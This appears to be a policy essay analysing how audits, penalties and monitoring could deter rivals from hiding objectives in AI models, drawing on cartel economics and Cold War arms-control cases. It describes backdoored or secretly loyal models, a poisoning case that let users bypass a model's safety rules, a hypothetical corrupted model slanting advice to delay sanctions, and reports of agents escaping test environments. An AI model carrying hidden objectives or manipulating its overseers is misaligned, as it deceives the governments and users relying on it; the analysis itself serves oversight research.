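If deterrence works perfectly, nobody hides anything and every alarm is false. The auditor knows this, so it has a strong incentive to ignore any alarm, since the penalty would fall on an innocent party and might wreck a useful agreement. But a rival that expects the auditor to ignore every alarm has no reason to fear the audit, so it hides an objective.

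Economists have studied this problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm secretly overproduces and when customers happen to buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, earn less, and then resume the cartel.

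In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that low demand caused the low price. They punish one another anyway, because a firm that expected no reaction to low prices would start to overproduce. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices in which low prices have a 2.5 per cent chance of triggering punishment in any normal week, and each punishment lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore compete for about ten weeks in every fifty. The numbers resemble estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

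The punishment is temporary, and this is what makes it bearable. Suppose an AI agreement gives each side a benefit worth 1 a year, with one audit a year, and an alarm suspends the rival's benefit for *n* years. Hiding an objective would bring a one-off gain of 1. With 10 per cent false alarms, a rival that always complies enjoys the benefit for ten years on average and then loses it for *n*, so its long-run average is 10/(10 + *n*) a year, and a suspension costs it *n* times that. Hiding raises the chance of a suspension by 50 percentage points. Ignoring any preference for early over late benefits, hiding doesn't pay if

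0.5 × 10*n* / (10 + *n*) > 1

which means that *n* must be more than 2.5. Three-year suspensions are enough, though an honest rival would spend 3 years in every 13 suspended for nothing. If the auditor moves the cut-off to 1 per cent false alarms and 21 per cent detection, suspensions have to last six years, but an honest rival suffers one only about once a century. So a cautious test with a longer penalty can be much kinder to the innocent.

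*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that when inspections continue indefinitely and both sides care less about later payoffs, a test can be judged by its average run lengths alone. These are the average times it takes to raise an alarm against a party that complies and against one that doesn't. At the 10 per cent setting they are 10 audits and 1.7, and at the 1 per cent setting they are 100 and almost 5. A negotiator may find these figures easier to discuss than error rates.

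Two features of the cartel don't carry over easily to audits. First, all the firms see the same price, but the auditor may be the only one who sees an audit's raw result, and it could invent an alarm or ignore one. An agreement would therefore need a scoring rule that both sides can check. Second, once the other firms have gone back to competing, each firm does best by competing too, so punishing doesn't hurt it further, whereas an auditor may hurt itself by imposing a penalty.

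### Investigating before penalising

An alarm can instead trigger an investigation, with the penalty depending on what it finds. Avenhaus and Krieger's model of nuclear safeguards is similar. The inspectorate always clears up a false alarm, so the accused bears only the burden of clearing it up. They can also assume that a thorough stocktaking at the end of each period is certain to find any violation. No examination of a neural network is that reliable, so some innocent rivals would remain under suspicion after the investigation.

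Investigating an alarm before imposing the full penalty helps a lot, even if the investigation is imperfect. Suppose an alarm from the first audit only delays the model's release, which lowers the rival's payoff by 0.5. During the delay, investigators with deeper access examine the weights and the training data. They confirm 80 per cent of the real objectives and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false alarms, and a confirmed finding lowers the rival's payoff by 3. The chance of a confirmed finding is then 48 per cent for a rival that hid something and 0.5 per cent for one that didn't. If 10 in every 100 models are corrupted, 91 per cent of confirmed findings are correct.

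| | Penalty on the first alarm | Delay first, penalty after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of complying | −0.3 | −0.065 |
| Value of hiding an objective | −1.4 | about −1 |
| Chance that a penalised rival is guilty | 40% | 91% |

Hiding is still a bad idea for the rival, and an honest rival loses about a fifth as much as before. The delay also keeps a corrupted model away from users while nobody is sure whether it is corrupted.

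The investigation has to end at some point. When a recorded fingerprint doesn't match, the cause could be a software fault, a damaged file or a deliberate swap, and the mismatch looks the same in each case. If the rival knows it can always blame a malfunction, the audit does little to deter it, because a violation it can explain away hardly counts as detected. The two sides would have to agree beforehand which records the rival must disclose at each step and what happens if it refuses. They could borrow the IAEA's rule that inspectors may report a failure to verify without proving a violation.

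They could also agree on how many unexplained alarms are normal. With a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest rival submitting ten models has about a 1 per cent chance of setting off four or more alarms. A rival that hides an objective in all ten has a 95 per cent chance. Treating four alarms as a breach would therefore rarely punish an honest rival and would usually catch one that cheats on every model. But a rival that hides an objective in only one of the ten would reach four alarms less than 4 per cent of the time, so each alarm still needs its own investigation.

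### How large the penalty can be

If an audit can raise false alarms, an honest rival will sometimes be penalized, and it may decide not to join if the penalty is too heavy. The penalty therefore has a maximum as well as a minimum. Without false alarms, there would be no such maximum, because a heavier penalty would deter more and never fall on an honest rival.

Take an illustrative developer for which membership of an agreement is worth 0.48 and following the rules costs 0.20, so honest membership is worth 0.28 before any penalties. Cheating brings an extra 0.35 and saves the 0.20, but hiding it costs 0.10, for a net gain of 0.45, which the developer keeps even if caught. It faces a fine with probability 50 per cent if it cheats and 6 per cent if it doesn't. For the fine *F* to deter cheating,

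(0.50 − 0.06)*F* > 0.45, so *F* > 1.02

and for an honest developer to prefer joining to staying outside,

0.06*F* < 0.28, so *F* < 4.67

Any fine between about 1 and 4.7 works. Halving the chance of catching a cheat raises the minimum to 2.4, and doubling the chance of fining an honest rival lowers the maximum to 2.3. If both happened, no fine would work, because deterring a cheat would take a fine of about 3.5, which is above the maximum.

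Whether the window exists at all doesn't depend on the size of the fine. If honest membership is worth *v*, the minimum is *G*/(*d* − *a*) and the maximum is *v*/*a*, so there is room between them only if

*d*/*a* > 1 + *G*/*v*

For this developer, the audit has to catch cheats at least 2.6 times as often as it accuses the innocent. Below that ratio, no change to the penalty can help, so the auditor should improve the test. The ratio also makes it impractical to rely on rare detection and a ruinous fine. With a 1 per cent chance of detection and a fine of 99, an honest developer would prefer to stay out if it were fined more than about once in 350 audits.

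The analysis so far treats the value of membership as fixed, but it probably grows with the number of rivals that join. Suppose it is 0.80 times the share of advanced AI capacity inside the agreement, so the 0.48 above corresponds to a 60 per cent share. With a fine of 1.46, which makes honesty beat cheating and staying out by the same margin, no honest developer would join until that share passed 36 per cent.

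Too many audits can also drive honest parties away. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that screens applicants, some of whom game its criteria, and audits that sometimes flag honest applicants by mistake. The firm's decisions are most accurate when it audits just enough to deter gaming. Beyond that level, extra audits only harm honest applicants, who eventually stop applying, and accuracy collapses. In the running example, where a false accusation costs 3, the auditor has to check 48 per cent of models. If honest membership is worth 0.2 per model, an honest rival leaves when the auditor checks more than 67 per cent.

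The same paper argues that better detection and heavier penalties are not interchangeable. Many combinations of the two deter equally well, but better detection takes resources, while a heavier penalty does more harm to the wrongly accused, and in the model that harm rises faster than the penalty does. Das and colleagues found that an auditor that can commit to its plan never loses from a heavier penalty, but this result seems to hold only if audits never accuse anyone wrongly.

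### Objectives that nobody chose

Some objectives get into a model by accident, because training rewarded something slightly different from what the developer wanted. The developer may not know they are there. Penalties can't directly deter this, because deterrence works by changing a decision, and here nobody decided to hide anything.

Unintended objectives also make audits less of a deterrent to deliberate hiding. Suppose 20 per cent of honest developers' models contain an unintended objective, and the auditor can't tell it from a planted one. An honest rival then fails the audit 20 per cent of the time instead of 10 (0.2 × 60 per cent plus 0.8 × 10 per cent), and the detection rate needed to deter hiding rises from 32.5 to 40 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues' model has a similar term. If one time in ten their solver produces the opposite of the answer it was aiming for, the effect of auditing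 on its incentives shrinks by a fifth.

A penalty for accidents could still make developers look for them, depending on how the agreement treats a developer that looked and found something. Suppose an accident happens in 20 per cent of models. A developer that audits its own model finds half of these accidents and can repair half of those it finds, but releases the model either way. The outside auditor catches 60 per cent of those that remain. The table shows the average penalty per model, ignoring false alarms and the cost of the developer's own audit.

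| Rule | Developer doesn't look | Developer looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 if it knew, nothing if it didn't | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 whether or not it knew | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 3 if it didn't know, 10 if it did | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 3, but nothing if it reported the objective before the audit | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Punishing only developers that knew about a hidden objective is the worst rule here, though it sounds the fairest, because a developer can avoid punishment by not looking. A heavier penalty for developers that knew than for those that didn't also discourages looking, unless repairs usually succeed. A penalty that is the same for both gives developers some reason to look, and forgiving objectives they report in time gives them twice as much. A rival that had planted an objective on purpose would gain little from this amnesty, since it would have to give the objective up.

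Outsiders can't tell whether a developer that runs every published audit method on its own models is looking for accidental objectives or practising until a planted one passes. An agreement that rewards self-audits should therefore require developers to report all the results, including failures.

### When someone else planted it

Someone other than the developer can also plant an objective deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. An audit that found this backdoor and blamed DeepSeek would have accused the wrong party.

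Banerjee and Aarne's possible culprits include foreign states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents working inside a laboratory. A penalty on the developer doesn't threaten any of them. It might even encourage them, since a third country that wanted the agreement to fail, or the auditor's own intelligence service, could plant an objective in a rival's model and wait for the auditor to find it.

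Excusing the developer creates the opposite problem, because every guilty rival will blame an insider. If audits find 60 per cent of hidden objectives but the auditor accepts that excuse two times in three, the chance of a penalty is 20 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent needed in the running example, even with no false alarms.

A reasonable compromise is to make the developer remove the objective, whoever planted it, and to base any further penalty on how well it guarded the model. Removal before release cancels most of a guilty rival's gain but does little more than delay an innocent one. To keep attackers out, Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect insider threats. The logs would also be evidence for setting the penalty. A developer could expect leniency if its records showed a break-in or an engineer acting alone, but not if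 it kept no records. A government that had itself ordered the objective planted would have to fake convincing records as well as hide the objective.

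## What would a rival lose if caught, and would the penalty be carried out?

A rival caught hiding an AI's objectives loses nothing until somebody acts on the finding. The American strategist Fred Iklé studied this problem in arms control for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), examining how likely it was that detection alone would fail to deter. In January 1961, while the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, he asked in *Foreign Affairs* what would happen after detection. As Brad Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé warned that even very good inspection won't deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

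The deterrence threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) assumes that the rival always suffers the loss *L* if the auditor catches it in time. Let *w* be the chance that somebody imposes the penalty. If exposure cancels the gain even without a penalty, for instance because the auditor can stop the release, the threshold becomes *G*/(*G* + *wL*). If the rival keeps its gain whenever nobody punishes it, the threshold rises to *G*/(*w*(*G* + *L*)). In the table, the penalty is three times the gain.

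| Chance that the penalty follows | Detection needed if exposure cancels the gain | Detection needed if an unpunished rival keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 25% | above 25% |
| 75% | above 31% | above 33% |
| 50% | above 40% | above 50% |
| 25% | above 57% | no rate is enough |
| 10% | above 77% | no rate is enough |

The best tool in the original AuditBench tests found 58 per cent of hidden behaviours. That detection rate would only just deter a rival that expected a penalty for one exposure in four, even if exposure always cancelled the gain from hiding.

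Iklé gave several reasons to expect a low *w*. He thought world opinion would do little harm to a violator, because "memory is so short". Sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The injured country might also not want to endanger other policies to punish an evasion that had already succeeded.

Iklé also distinguished two kinds of military response. "Restorative" measures put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, and he summed up the cheat's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". "Punitive" measures leave the cheat worse off than it would have been without the agreement, but they require what he called a double sacrifice from the injured country, which must spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

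With a restorative response, *L* is whatever the agreement was worth to the rival. The threshold is 25 per cent if the agreement is worth three times the gain from cheating, and 80 per cent if it is worth a quarter of the gain. A rival that would prefer to have no agreement loses nothing when the other side withdraws, so no detection rate deters it. It could withdraw openly, but if it cheats instead, the other side stays bound until it discovers the cheating.

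### What the auditor could threaten

| Penalty | What the rival loses | What it costs the punisher | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Privacy, and time if releases have to wait | Auditors' time | Yes, apart from secrets already seen |
| No more chips | Computing power, until it can make or smuggle its own | Sales, and later a rival with its own chip industry | The ban can, the new industry can't |
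| Closed markets | Revenue from those markets | A product its own people use | Yes |
| Expulsion from a shared project | Later results | The rival's contribution, and a view of its work | Partly, if trust returns |
| The other side resumes its own development | The benefits of mutual restraint | The same benefits | Only with a new agreement |
| Sabotage | A model, a data centre or months of work | Retaliation, possibly war | No |

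A government is more likely to impose a small penalty than a large one. Suppose the auditor would carry out a penalty equal to the gain nine times in ten, and a penalty nine times the gain only one time in twenty. If exposure cancels the gain, the small penalty deters a rival once the chance of detection reaches 53 per cent, while the large one requires 69 per cent, so the small penalty deters better. Closer inspection does a rival little harm on its own, but it raises the chance of catching the next violation.

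A chip ban could be a severe penalty because so few companies make advanced AI chips. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose fines, criminal charges and a ban on future shipments for anyone caught smuggling chips. Governments could apply the same ban to a developer caught hiding an AI's objective.

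But this penalty is mostly available to the United States and its allies against China, which has an emerging chip industry of its own. China would need a different penalty against an American developer. A restriction already in force adds nothing to *L*, because the rival suffers it whether it complies or cheats. Washington already limits chip exports, so it could threaten to tighten those limits, or it could relax them if China complies and threaten to restore them.

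A rival can be expelled only if it belongs to a joint project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an international AI consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, but say it has interested policymakers less than a single national project has. Resuming development is again Iklé's restorative measure, and the rival will believe the threat only if the auditor would be better off restarting than continuing the pause.

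Several of these penalties depend on third countries. Roberts observed in 2001 that when cheating doesn't endanger a treaty's other members, there may be nobody willing to enforce the treaty. Middle Eastern countries had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian countries had shown little in Iraq's. A model secretly loyal to one state might give advice that works against a single rival's interests without visibly harming anyone else. That rival might then have to impose the penalties alone.

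Third countries also have to believe the evidence. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it failed to convince many of its own allies of these "Yellow Rain" allegations. Roberts adds that some of them may have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. The output of an AI audit is harder to explain to a foreign minister than a photograph of a missile, so an accused rival would find many governments willing to call the accusation unproven.

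Roberts was more hopeful than Iklé about some of the tools. Since 1961 governments had built specialised bodies to handle violations and had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies instead of whole economies. Robert Gallucci, a US negotiator with North Korea in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in moving its leaders.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences so that neither side would feel safe enough to strike first. It allowed large new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outwards. In about 1979 the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The site was more than 465 miles from the nearest border, and the radar faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory (*Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, Los Angeles Times, 1989).

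Moscow claimed that the radar tracked objects in space. Michael Krepon's essay *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) retells the account of two Soviet arms control experts. They wrote that the defence minister and the General Staff chose the site mainly to save money, because building at a legal site in the far north would have been extremely hard. Nobody foresaw how much political trouble the choice would cause.

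The dispute then went through these steps:

- On 24 December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty. George Washington University later published the note.
- In October 1987 Moscow stopped construction. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.
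- On 31 August 1988 American negotiators in Geneva insisted that only dismantling would correct the violation, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1988). They called new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until then, and threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given them legal grounds to leave the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*).
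- In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to take the station down without conditions. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it had "directly and openly" violated the treaty.
- By late May 1990 demolition had begun, as the Washington Post reported in *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

The penalty worked because the Soviet Union wanted something that the United States could withhold. In Krepon's judgement, Gorbachev "wanted and needed" a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and the radar was blocking it. Washington had to delay a treaty that it also had reasons to want, but it did not have to build or attack anything. The radar was 30 storeys high, so Moscow could not hide it, and it was unfinished, so pulling it down cancelled the whole gain. Even then the two sides argued over how much to remove. The State Department's *Memorandum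 of Conversation* records Soviet negotiators proposing to remove only the face of the antenna and keep the building.

The penalty, however, failed as a deterrent. If the two Soviet experts are right, the people who chose the site never weighed the loss of future treaties against the money they were saving, so the threat could not have influenced them. An AI agreement would need to name its penalties before anyone trains a model, and the officials who might order a hidden objective would have to know about them.

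Shevardnadze also implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders about the radar. So an auditor may accuse a government that doesn't know the truth itself. That can make the violation easier to correct, because new or misinformed leaders can blame someone else and give way without admitting their own guilt. Even so, demolition didn't start until seven months after Shevardnadze's speech, which by his account came more than four years after the first American complaints.

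### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a report for the US Congress, traces how Russia came to break it.

According to US intelligence, Russia began developing the missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, this time to less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked legal, but together they helped Russia develop a banned weapon.

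American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and made a public accusation in July 2014. Russia denied everything and evidently deployed the missile in December 2016. The treaty's commission for settling such disputes met in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve this one. On 8 December 2017 the United States announced economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile and began research on a missile of its own. It gave Russia 60 days' notice on 4 December 2018, suspended its treaty obligations on 2 February 2019 and withdrew on 2 August 2019.

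Russia's violation had been detected, and all of the allies agreed that it broke the treaty, according to NATO (2019), yet the treaty did not end until more than five years after the public accusation. In June 2019 NATO said that it would not mirror what Russia did and had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, so it declined in advance to make much of Iklé's double sacrifice.

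The largest penalty, U.S. withdrawal from the treaty, also lifted the limits on Russia. Krepon, who says he is guessing, suggests that Russia's generals had resented the treaty since Gorbachev signed it and wanted their missiles back. If so, the treaty's end gave them roughly what they wanted, and *L* was about zero. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that President Trump also cited China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover, as a reason for leaving.

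Russia kept its gain. In August 2025 it ended the moratorium it had declared after the treaty collapsed, Ukrainska Pravda (2025) reported. By the end of October, a Ukrainian official had told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August (*Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty*, 2025). A later Reuters investigation found that debris strongly indicated the missile's use, according to Kohanets's *The Russian Missile That Killed the INF Treaty Found in Wreckage*. The United States has meanwhile fielded launchers that can fire Tomahawk missiles from land, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The treaty would have banned those launchers too. Both sides now have what they had agreed to give up, the outcome Iklé called "tails we're even".

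In its 2014 accusation, the United States gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence, and it made the missile's Russian designation public only in late 2017. Governments often withhold such details to protect their sources. An auditor that found a hidden objective would face a similar choice about what to disclose, because the proof that would convince other countries would also help developers prepare for the next audit.

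### When no penalty is left

Every threat discussed so far works only if the rival is still weak enough to punish. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage that AI might give a state. With the first, the state could overpower its rivals' conventional forces, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. With the second, a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize their nuclear deterrent, leaving other states at its mercy. They think the first mover's lead might last for years or indefinitely.

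If a hidden objective gave its owner a lead of that second kind before anyone found it, the owner would keep *G*, nobody could impose a fine or a ban, and *L* would be zero. If audits eventually found 60 per cent of such objectives but half of those finds came too late for a penalty, the overall detection probability *p* would be only 30 per cent.

Deterrence weakens well before that extreme, because *G* grows while the worst available penalty stays the same. If the penalty is fixed at 3, the threshold is 25 per cent for a gain of 1, 75 per cent for a gain of 9, 90 per cent for 27 and 99 per cent for 297.

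A hidden objective might also weaken the penalty directly. Suppose officials in the auditor's government ask a corrupted model whether to impose sanctions on the country that built it. The model could lower *w* just by making the case for waiting sound slightly better than it is, without giving its owner any visible advantage. Nobody has shown this happening, but a missile or a radar could not influence the decision in this way.

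### The case for and against threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose penalising a rival before it gains an advantage, since doing so afterwards may be impossible. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds. The responses escalate from spying to covert damage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail, then to open cyberattacks on cooling and power, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

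They argue that great powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it. The threat doesn't depend on a court or a coalition, so many of the reasons for a low *w* don't apply. It also gives a state leverage to demand inspections.

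MIRI proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence and would include destroying AI infrastructure among the last resorts. Its staff distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens a loss, from deterrence by denial, which stops the violation from succeeding. Sabotage can both punish and deny. When the gain *G* might be overwhelming, denial is more useful because it removes *G*, while punishment requires a loss *L* large enough to match it.

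Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the arrangement could escalate. A rival might misread a limited cyberattack as the start of a war, so they want each side to explain its steps in advance and to build data centres far from cities. They also accept that states would need a way to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

The threat is even less suited to hidden objectives, because the proposal targets large, visible training projects. A hidden objective is stored in the model's weights, which the owner can copy. Wrecking one data centre would leave any copies elsewhere intact, and it would also cut off every unrelated service that ran there.

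The threat is also least believable when the evidence is weak, unless the stakes are enormous. Suppose retaliation for a strike would do the auditor 5 units of harm, and striking a guilty rival would prevent 10. In the earlier example, a first alarm was right 40 per cent of the time, so striking would prevent 4 units on average and the auditor would hold back. A finding confirmed by investigation was right 91 per cent of the time, so striking would prevent 9.1 and the threat would be credible. But if the auditor feared a rival's permanent dominance and put the harm at 100, it would strike on an alarm with only a 6 per cent chance of being right. A government frightened enough to carry out the threat reliably would therefore also strike innocent rivals, and it could not undo the destruction of their data centres.

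Covert sabotage also undermines the audits. Once both sides are known to corrupt each other's training data and weights, a developer caught with a hidden objective can more plausibly blame the other side's agents. Covert sabotage is a poor warning as well. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to disguise many attacks, and a developer that blames its failed run on a software bug has no reason to behave differently next time.

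MIRI expects governments to make such threats if their leaders believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A suspicion that a rival's model slants its advice would not frighten them nearly as much. Sabotage may therefore have some value as a last resort against a project that is about to give one state lasting dominance. It would be reckless as the standard penalty for failing an audit, and a rival would probably not believe the threat.

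### Penalties that exist now

The European Union has the most concrete penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (The Legal 500, 2026) confirms that the summer's amendments kept the power to fine but postponed other parts of the law.

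A developer with a turnover of €50 billion would face a fine of at most €1.5 billion. If it expected to keep its gain and thought it had a 50 per cent chance of paying the full fine, the fine would deter it only from hiding an objective worth less than €750 million. Losing the European market would hurt it more. If a fifth of its sales were there, it would lose €10 billion a year in revenue.

The law requires providers to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, so a developer with a hidden objective would probably be punished for leaving information out of these documents. The EU separately bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, and that ban might cover an objective that manipulated users.

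The Commission has started slowly. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies must report them. The penalties also fall on companies, so a government that had ordered the hidden objective could reimburse the company for the fine.

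The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, has no comparable penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. The one-page text calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations and a board committee that tracks repairs, but it creates no enforceable federal requirement, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026). *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that such commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter in a lawsuit years from now.

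A laboratory's own pledge to host outside evaluators has the same weakness. If the laboratory turned them away or ignored their findings, it would lose some reputation and perhaps some customers. How much it lost would depend on whether the evaluators were free to speak publicly.

The United States and China, the two governments best placed to audit each other, have so far only held talks. IANS reports that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to start a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for AI incidents, after official talks on AI had resumed in May. Either government could use the channel to accuse the other of having a hidden objective in its model, but any penalty would still have to come from measures that each government controls by itself, such as chip exports or access to its market.

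## Would detection come in time, and would both sides accept the audits it takes?

Even a penalty that a government is sure to impose fails if the auditor finds the violation too late. The response window is the time from the start of a violation until a response can no longer undo the advantage gained. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out how much monitoring a given window requires and whether two rival countries would pay for it. The violation in Gan's model is a secret advance in AI capability during an agreed pause, so the model needs some adaptation to apply to hidden objectives.

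Gan tests the kind of agreement that *AI 2040* recommends in a scenario known as Plan A. The AI Futures Project, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a nonprofit research foundation, published it in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, move their AI chips into data centres that both can audit, pause in 2035 when AI systems match the best human experts, and resume in 2040. They also make research public, partly so that no government can train a secret loyalty into a model.

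### Four outcomes and what they are worth

In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind each choose whether to pause or advance in secret. Each can end up in one of four positions.

| Outcome for one country | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other side doesn't respond | *T* | 3.2 |
| Both pause | *C* | 2.5 |
| Both race | *R* | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other side advances | *S* | 0.6 |

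These values follow from a few assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and control over what advanced AI does to the balance of power is worth another 4. The countries split that control equally unless one of them breaks out alone and takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and breaking out alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

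Without monitoring, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

### The monitoring that deters and the monitoring both would buy

Monitors in the model make findings at random moments, at an average rate of *m* per month. If the response window is *w* months long, the chance that they find nothing in that time is *e*^(−*mw*), where *e* is about 2.718. A cheat that escapes gets *T*. If monitors catch it in time, the other side resumes development and the cheat gets *R*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

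*C* ≥ *e*^(−*mw*) *T* + (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) *R*

Subtracting *R* from both sides leaves *C* − *R* ≥ *e*^(−*mw*)(*T* − *R*), and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

*m* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)) / *w*

With Gan's values the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so monitors need to average 0.032 findings a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to discover a violation, but would have a 32 per cent chance of doing so within the 12-month window.

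That 32 per cent is the same deterrence threshold, *G*/(*G* + *L*). A cheat gains *T* − *C* = 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses *C* − *R* = 1.5 if caught, so the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. Gan's contribution is to turn the threshold into a rate of discovery, which has to be higher when there is less time to respond.

A country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 5 per cent, monitors would need to make 0.25 findings a month, about eight times as many.

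Monitoring also has to be cheap enough for both sides to join. Gan sets its cost to each country at 27 times *m*, which both pay in advance. A country joins only if *C* − 27*m* is at least *R*, so

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / 27 = 0.056

At the start of the pause the agreement works, because it needs 0.032 findings a month and both sides would accept up to 0.056. But even 0.056 would give only a 49 per cent chance of catching a violation within 12 months. Reducing a cheat's chance of success to 5 per cent would lower each side's payoff by 6.7, when the whole pause is worth 2.5.

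### Why the window shrinks

A pause stops research on stronger models, but in Gan's model both countries keep adding chips. Computing capacity doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a research programme could run twice as fast after a year. The gap between the two countries stays the same, but the later the trailing country starts cheating, the less time it needs to close the gap.

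The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project, and in his model they imply that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas. As the gap narrows, the follower has fewer ideas to pick up and has to rely on its own slower research.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
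|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than accept as much monitoring as that takes. They start to prefer racing 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, and the two limits on *m* meet.

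Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the ceiling on *m*, so a window of 3.45 months is enough. Cooperation then lasts at least until month 31.8, after which a cheat could no longer catch up before the leader resumes on schedule at the end of Gan's 36-month pause. Doubling the cost raises the required window to 13.8 months, longer than it ever is, so the countries never reach an agreement. Slow responses also shorten the pause. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation ends at month 14.8, and if it needs two, at month 10.9.

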